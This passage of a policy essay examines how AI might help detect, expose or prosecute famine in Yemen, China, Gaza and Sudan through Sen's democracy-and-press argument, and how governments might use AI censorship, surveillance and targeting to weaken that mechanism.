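The table lists what AI could have done about each cause. AI would have been most useful where aid agencies could act on its results themselves, for example by adjusting cash payments or estimating hunger remotely.

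| Cause of hunger | Entitlement it damaged | Most AI could plausibly do | Whose decision is still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port closures and broken cranes | Exchange: imported food costs more | Speed up cargo checks, redirect ships | The coalition, Israel and the Houthis |
| Attacks on farms and boats | Endowment and production | Map damage, guide mine clearance | Military commanders |
| Divided central bank and weak rial | Exchange: money buys less | Track prices weekly, adjust cash aid | Both central banks |
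| Unpaid public salaries | Violation: workers don't get pay they are owed | Clean up payrolls, pay by phone | Both authorities, on sharing revenue |
| Scarce, expensive fuel | Exchange and production | Plan fuller lorries and shorter routes | The coalition, the Houthis and fuel importers |
| Taxes and checkpoints | Exchange: food costs more, work is scarcer | Find cheaper routes, record tolls | Houthi and government officials |
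| Diversion and obstruction of aid | None, strictly, since aid is charity | Detect duplicate claims and missing stock | Houthi leaders |
| Aid cuts | None, strictly | Choose recipients better, lower costs | Donor governments |
| Encirclement in Taiz | Exchange: little food gets in | Send cash by phone, plan stocks in advance | Houthi commanders |
| Missing hunger data | None directly | Estimate hunger from prices, imports and phone interviews | Authorities who permit surveys |

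## Could AI change the politics that permits starvation?

In Yemen, ministers, commanders and donors made most of the decisions that kept food from people. Sen thought such decision-makers behave better when they have to win elections and read criticism in the newspapers. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he wrote that no independent democracy with a relatively free press had ever had a substantial famine. If he is right, AI might prevent some famines or cause some, depending on whether it makes governments easier or harder to criticise.

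### Why Sen trusted elections and newspapers

Rulers rarely go hungry in a famine, so they need some other reason to stop it. Elections give them one, and a free press tells them what is happening in remote districts, including what their own officials would rather not report. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, quotes Sen's claim that famines are easy to prevent and that an elected government facing criticism "cannot help but make such an effort". The effort can be as simple as public employment of the kind Maharashtra organised in the 1970s, which Sen (2019) recommends in *The Political Economy of Hunger*.

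Sen credits the *Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, with helping to force the government into proper relief of the Bengal famine in the autumn of 1943. Wartime censorship kept most accounts of the famine out of print, but the rules did not clearly cover photographs. On 22 August the editor, Ian Stephens, published pictures of people starving in the city's streets, and he published more a week later. The pictures soon reached Delhi and London, and in October he followed them with fierce editorials.

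The photographs had a limited effect. The war cabinet still refused in September to divert ships. Relief improved most after late October, when Lord Wavell, the new viceroy, brought in the army. London had chosen Wavell in June, before the pictures appeared. Sen, quoted in ThePrint, argues that public criticism and parliamentary pressure would have stopped officials from thinking as they did. Bengal had an elected provincial government, but only a minority of adults could vote for it, and the people who controlled the ships answered to voters in Britain.

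### Does the evidence support Sen?

Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, tested the argument inside India. They compared how 16 states responded to poor harvests and flood damage between 1958 and 1992. All of the states held elections, but some had many more newspaper readers than others. In outline, the test was

relief = state effect + year effect + a × damage + b × newspapers + c × (damage × newspapers).

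Besley and Burgess found that governments gave more relief for the same damage where more people read newspapers. They also found that governments responded more where elections put more pressure on them.

According to The Communication Initiative, states where newspaper circulation was 1 percent higher gave out 2.4 percent more public food and spent 5.5 percent more on disaster relief. Taken literally, the second figure means that 10 percent more circulation would bring nearly 70 percent more relief. Some of that association probably has other causes, since states with many newspaper readers tend to have better schools and richer taxpayers. The study also measured relief, not deaths, but it is still good evidence that a press makes elected governments more attentive, which is half of Sen's argument.

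Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer (2009), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, asked when a government would gain by letting people die. They assumed that leaders want to stay in office, so they must please whoever keeps them there. In a democracy that means a large share of the voters, while a dictator may need only some army officers and party officials. Money spent on relief can't be spent on these supporters, so even an elected government may do nothing when a famine threatens few of its supporters.

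As an invented example, suppose a famine threatens 3 percent of voters, who will all vote against a government that ignores them. Paying for relief would cost the government the votes of another 5 percent, who resent the taxes. Relief then wins votes only if

3 + 97s > 5,

where s is the share of other voters who would punish the government for letting people starve. That share has to exceed about 2 percent, and newspapers can easily make the difference. If the famine threatened 10 percent of voters, relief would win votes without anyone else's sympathy. If foreign donors paid for the food, fewer voters would resent it.

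Plümper and Neumayer's data fit this account. Famines killed fewer people in democracies, but some people still died. Death tolls were lower when a famine threatened a larger share of the population and plenty of food aid was available, especially in democracies.

Several cases look like exceptions to Sen's rule. Myhrvold-Hanssen points to the Indian state of Bihar, where drought brought severe hunger in 1966 and 1967. Scholars dispute how many people died. Voters removed the state's ruling Congress party, but too late to protect those who went hungry in 1966, and the state declared a famine only after that, in April 1967. In Malawi, which had held multiparty elections since 1994, hunger killed at least several hundred people and perhaps thousands in 2001 and 2002.

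Sen can answer that these famines were not "substantial", or that Malawi's democracy barely functioned. Both answers are reasonable, but a rule that can exclude every apparent counterexample this way becomes hard to test. Daniel (2005), in *Sen on famines and democracy*, calls the rule a slogan and notes that Kenya avoided famine after independence without being a democracy. Kenya shows that something other than elections can prevent famines, though this does not contradict Sen, who never said that dictatorships must have them.

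India also shows how much hunger a democracy will tolerate. The political scientist Dan Banik, in an article that Kituuka (2010) reposted, observed that Indian officials respond well to a visible threat of famine but overlook starvation in isolated places. AI could probably help Sen's mechanism most by making those isolated deaths visible. Software could read clinic records, local newspapers and complaints about ration shops in a dozen languages, and find that 400 scattered deaths had the same cause. A reporter could then publish the total on the front page. Besley and Burgess's result suggests that politicians would respond, as long as local newspapers still existed to report it.

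### China's famine and the harvest reports

A government may fail to stop a famine because it doesn't know about it or doesn't care enough to act. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 is the strongest case for better information. The famine followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise quickly by putting farmers into huge communes. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million, and The Irish Times' *Deaths from famine are rising from Sudan to Gaza* gives 36 million.

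Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, found that rural China kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine. They also found that death rates during the famine were higher in regions that grew more food per person, which was not the case in normal years.

They explain this by how the state collected grain. It set each region's quota from the harvest it expected, took a larger share from more productive regions, and did not lower the quota when the harvest fell short. This example uses invented figures for two provinces of equal population, where each person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year.

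| Kilograms per person | Fertile province | Poor province |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 240 |
| State quota | 180 | 20 |
| Left if the harvest is as expected | 220 | 220 |
| Harvest after a 15% fall | 340 | 204 |
| Left after the same quota | 160 | 184 |
| Left if officials had promised 10% more than usual | 120 | 160 |

A fall of 15 percent, about the size of China's in 1959, leaves both provinces short, and the fertile one is worse off. But they have still grown 544 kilograms for every 400 they need, so the state could have fed everyone by taking 144 kilograms instead of 200. Meng, Qian and Yared conclude that the rigid quotas caused an important part of the deaths, though not all.

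China's leaders did not know how bad the harvest was. Local officials competed to report record crops, and after the purges of 1957 few people dared to contradict them. Sen notes that at the height of the famine the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. Modern satellites and crop models could have shown by the autumn of 1959 that most of that grain did not exist. If the leaders had believed the estimate and cut the quotas, they could have saved millions of people.

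In a state where officials are afraid to report bad harvests, an AI system would still depend on those officials for data. A crop model learns to estimate grain yields from the greenness of fields by comparing images with yields measured on the ground. If officials inflated those measurements by 30 percent, the model would overestimate harvests by about 30 percent everywhere, even with perfect images. During the Great Leap, officials also moved rice plants from several fields into one to impress visitors, and officials today could learn which fields the model checks and stage those too. Random measurements by independent surveyors would fix much of this, but someone would have to protect surveyors who reported a disaster.

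Mao received some accurate information about the Great Leap Forward. When Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the policy in July 1959, Mao dismissed him and began another campaign against doubters. China exported about four million tonnes of grain that year. A more accurate grain count could even have done harm by helping officials find grain that villagers had hidden to stay alive. Earlier knowledge would probably have saved many lives, since the government did eventually change course and imported grain in 1961. But it would not have saved everyone, because the country's leaders had partly chosen to remain ignorant.

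### Famine in Gaza

The Israeli government had ample information about Gaza in 2025. Israel controls all food entering the territory and blocked nearly all aid from early March to mid-May, saying that this would help defeat Hamas, the armed group that ruled there and had attacked Israel in October 2023. In May the IPC projected that nearly 500,000 people would fall into Phase 5. On 22 August the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025), an expert panel that checks possible famine findings, confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. It judged conditions in North Gaza to be as bad or worse but had too little evidence about the people there to classify the area.

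Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the finding "an outright lie", according to DW (2025). His government demanded a retraction, and Jewish News' *Israel demands retraction of ‘fraudulent’ Gaza famine report* (2025) reports that it threatened to ask the IPC's donors to stop funding it. The United States called the report part of a false narrative from Hamas.

Israel's most specific charge was that the IPC had lowered its threshold for child malnutrition from 30 to 15 percent. The IPC replied that it had used long-established standards, according to JURIST's *Famine confirmed in Gaza, sparking renewed calls for ceasefire and humanitarian access* (2025). The 30 percent threshold applies when surveyors compare children's weight with their height, and the 15 percent threshold applies when they measure the upper arm, which is quicker and usually identifies fewer children. The IPC's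 rules already allowed both methods before the war.

The evidence on deaths was weaker. The analysts who first studied Gaza disagreed about it, so the committee judged whether deaths had probably crossed the threshold. It labelled the finding "famine with reasonable evidence", a less certain grade than the IPC's highest. Clinic records support the committee's judgement. The clinics treated about 2,700 malnourished children in January 2025 and nearly 17,000 in August.

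Gaza's famine classification ended in December 2025, two months after a ceasefire allowed in much more food, according to South Asian Daily's *Global hunger monitor says famine has ended in Gaza* (2025). In July 2026 the IPC's *Humanitarian assistance drives food security and nutrition gains* (2026) put the whole territory in Phase 3, with nobody in Phase 5. The IPC expected 1.4 million people, about two thirds of the population, to be in Phase 3 or worse by the end of the year, and estimated that the figure would be 1.9 million without food aid.

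Israel rejected this report too, and the argument was much like the one over Bengal. *Severe conditions in Gaza* (Halabi, 2026) reports that COGAT, the Israeli military body that manages aid to Gaza, said 1.8 million tons of food had entered since the ceasefire and food prices had fallen by 72 percent. That much food would be about 3 kilograms per person per day, six times the weight of a basic grain ration. But the total does not show who ate the food, and the IPC found that 83 percent of households had no income. Mercy Corps' *Statement on Release of Latest IPC Hunger Report in Gaza* (2026) reports that families could not consistently afford nutritious food.

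Gaza also reveals a gap in Sen's rule. Israel has a lively press and elections, but Gazans can't vote in them. The UN's Tom Fletcher saw a growing number of Israelis who wanted food let in (UN, 2025). But voters are generally slower to punish their leaders for hunger in an enemy's territory than for hunger at home.

### Sudan's hidden hunger

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In August 2024 the IPC's review committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near El Fasher in Darfur. It later found famine in several other places, including El Fasher. That December Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, dismissed talk of famine as "pure fabrication", The Irish Times reports, and his government stopped taking part in the IPC. Aid workers say that both sides have kept food from areas the other controls. *Sudan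 Leader Claims War Sides Hide Famine* (Ncube, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Sudanese politician Yasir Arman accused both sides of hiding an imminent famine.

Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab could still use satellite images to follow the RSF's siege of El Fasher, which trapped hundreds of thousands of people. By late August 2025, the lab had mapped more than 30 kilometres of earth walls that the RSF had built around the city. The walls made it harder to smuggle food in or to escape. The lab also reported that people were eating animal feed.

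These reports did not save the city. The UN Security Council had demanded in June 2024 that the RSF end the siege, but no government enforced the demand. The RSF captured El Fasher in October 2025 and killed large numbers of civilians. The Yale researchers then found what appeared to be bodies and bloodstained ground in new images. They had detected the danger more than a year in advance and documented it in detail, so better image analysis could have done little more than speed up their work.

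The absence of a new famine classification in late 2026 is weak evidence that there was no famine, because the review committee did not have enough survey data for a full analysis. allAfrica's *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine* (2026) reports that in October 2026 surveyors found acute malnutrition in 38 percent of children in one South Darfur camp and 30.8 percent in another, both above the threshold for Famine.

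Drought has made the hunger in Sudan worse. By October 2026 it covered more than half the country, and crops were growing poorly on 64 percent of North Darfur's farmland. A report by the Somoud Alliance, a Sudanese civilian coalition, is therefore too simple in blaming the war and not natural causes (allAfrica, *Famine in Sudan Is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster*, 2026). Air strikes, looting and clashes have also hit markets in the Kordofan region, next to Darfur, more than 170 times in 2026, and the UN's appeal for Sudan was less than half funded.

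### From satellite image to courtroom

AI can make this kind of monitoring much cheaper. A program compares two images of the same place and marks what has changed, such as a burned field, a collapsed roof or a new wall. Other software detects heat from fires. Analysts then check these places against photographs, news reports and witnesses. A small team could watch hundreds of villages this way and notice that soldiers had burned the granaries in 30 of them within a month.

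Images show land and buildings better than they show people. In Gaza, the review committee reported that the war had damaged nearly 90 percent of cropland by late July 2025, and it could see tents crowded along the coast. But it could not tell from images how many children in North Gaza were malnourished, so it left the area unclassified.

One way to use the evidence in international law is through the UN Security Council. In May 2018 the council unanimously passed Resolution 2417, which condemns starving civilians as a method of war and unlawfully blocking aid. The resolution asks the UN secretary-general to report quickly when a conflict threatens to cause famine, and notes that the council can impose sanctions on those who obstruct aid. Satellite images and hunger forecasts can provide evidence for such a report within days. But the council has to agree to act, and any of its five permanent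 members can veto sanctions.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally starve civilians as a method of warfare by depriving them of things they need to survive, including by deliberately blocking relief. A prosecutor could use satellite images to show that soldiers destroyed wells and crops. The court has accepted such images before, including in its 2016 conviction of a man who had destroyed shrines in Timbuktu. If a program flagged the damage automatically, the defence could ask how often it makes mistakes, so an analyst would have to confirm the damage and explain the method.

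Proving intent is harder, because an army may say that it burned a field to clear a line of fire. AI could help by finding a pattern, such as attacks that repeatedly hit food stores and spared nearby buildings, or by searching thousands of intercepted messages for an order. In *Once again, perpetrators expect to get away with the war crime* (Dembowski, 2025), Alex de Waal argues that a hospital can be bombed by accident, but starvation takes weeks, so those responsible have time to notice and stop. A dated famine forecast could therefore help prove that a commander knew what a siege was doing, though this also gives the commander another reason to suppress forecasts.

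In November 2024 ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, on charges that included starvation as a method of warfare. Israel rejects the charges and the court's jurisdiction. Starvation is harder to charge in Sudan. The court's founding treaty originally covered starvation only in wars between states. Governments agreed in 2019 to extend the crime to civil wars, but the change binds only countries that ratify it, and Sudan has not joined the court. Prosecutors can investigate crimes in Darfur because the Security Council referred the region to them in 2005, but they would probably have to charge the siege's organisers with other crimes, such as extermination or persecution.

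### What governments can do with AI

Governments can also use AI to weaken both of the mechanisms Sen relied on. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) examined posts on nearly 1,400 Chinese websites and found that censors often left criticism of officials alone but deleted posts that might bring people together to protest. A government that does this can learn about hunger from its citizens' complaints without letting them organise against it. That might have saved many people in China in 1959, when the leadership lacked information, but it would not help people whom a government had chosen to starve.

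AI makes such selective censorship easier. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset for training a language model to find sensitive posts. Its 133,000 examples included a complaint about rural poverty, and its priority topics included food safety scandals. Older systems searched for banned words, which people could avoid with jokes and misspellings. A language model can recognise the meaning of a post about an empty village granary even if the writer never mentions hunger.

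Surveillance can also deter protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This supports Amodei's doubt that AI naturally favours democracy. The students and soldiers who turned against Haile Selassie over the Wollo famine would have found it harder to organise under such surveillance.

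AI-generated fakes threaten the credibility of photographs like those the *Statesman* published. By July 2025 anyone could generate a convincing picture of a starving child, though President Trump said that month that Gaza had "real starvation" and that "you can't fake that". A government can circulate fakes or dismiss real pictures as fake. AI systems can also cast doubt on real pictures by mistake. In August 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, misidentified a photograph of a malnourished girl in Gaza as a picture of a child in Yemen in 2018. The photographer, Omar al-Qattaa, had taken it in Gaza City that month.

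News organisations can respond by publishing the original file, its location and a digital signature from the camera. Satellite images are harder for a warring party to forge if several companies photograph the same place. But governments can restrict those companies. Until 2020, for example, American law kept US firms from selling detailed images of Israel and the Palestinian territories.

AI can also help armies fight. The magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, though the army disputed the magazine's description of how soldiers used the system. More accurate targeting could spare bakeries and wells if commanders wanted it to, but it could also let an army keep fighting for longer. With drones that recognise vehicles, an army besieging a town might need only a few operators instead of a soldier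 on every track. Since war causes most modern famines, military use may be the most dangerous way AI affects hunger.

### Does exposure stop a siege?

De Waal thinks famine returned because leaders expect to get away with causing it. By about 2015, he argues, most governments accepted that starving civilians was wrong, and famine had nearly disappeared. He sees the siege of Tigray in 2021 as the turning point. Ireland tried to bring it before the Security Council, but the Biden administration feared pushing Ethiopia towards Russia or China. In the World Peace Foundation's *Hunger and War Economies*, de Waal adds that rising powers have put state sovereignty above human rights, while the United States has excused its allies.

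If he is right, making starvation more visible will change little on its own. Suppose a commander continues a siege as long as its military value is greater than the punishment he expects:

value > chance of exposure × chance that someone acts × cost of the punishment.

Suppose a leader conducting a siege would lose ten times its value to him if he were punished. If the chance of exposure is 60 percent and the chance that exposure leads to action is 10 percent, his expected loss is 0.6 times the siege's value, so he continues. Near-perfect monitoring, with a 95 percent chance of exposure, raises the expected loss to only 0.95 times that value, so he still continues. If the chance of exposure stays at 60 percent but the chance of action rises to 50 percent, his expected loss is 3 times the siege's value, and he should stop.

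The best reply to de Waal is that exposure can make action more likely, and he provides some of the evidence. He says that Israel let more aid into Gaza whenever American pressure became strong, in the spring of 2024 and several times in 2025. The aid was never enough, but it made a difference. In Sudan, the army-led government agreed to reopen the Adré crossing from Chad on 15 August 2024, two weeks after the famine finding in Zamzam. It had closed the crossing to aid in February. American-backed peace talks had also begun that week in August, so the finding was probably not the only reason. Lorries crossed within days, although permits remained slow.

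In both cases a powerful outsider wanted something from the side that controlled the crossing. American officials had much less influence over the RSF at El Fasher, where the evidence was just as clear. Exposure may therefore work best when it targets a besieger's suppliers, since a government with trade and alliances to protect has more to lose from it than a militia commander does. UN experts and journalists have used flight records and satellite images to investigate claims that the United Arab Emirates sends weapons to the RSF, which the Emirates denies. AI could track those flights, match weapons in battlefield videos to their export records and find the companies that paid for them.
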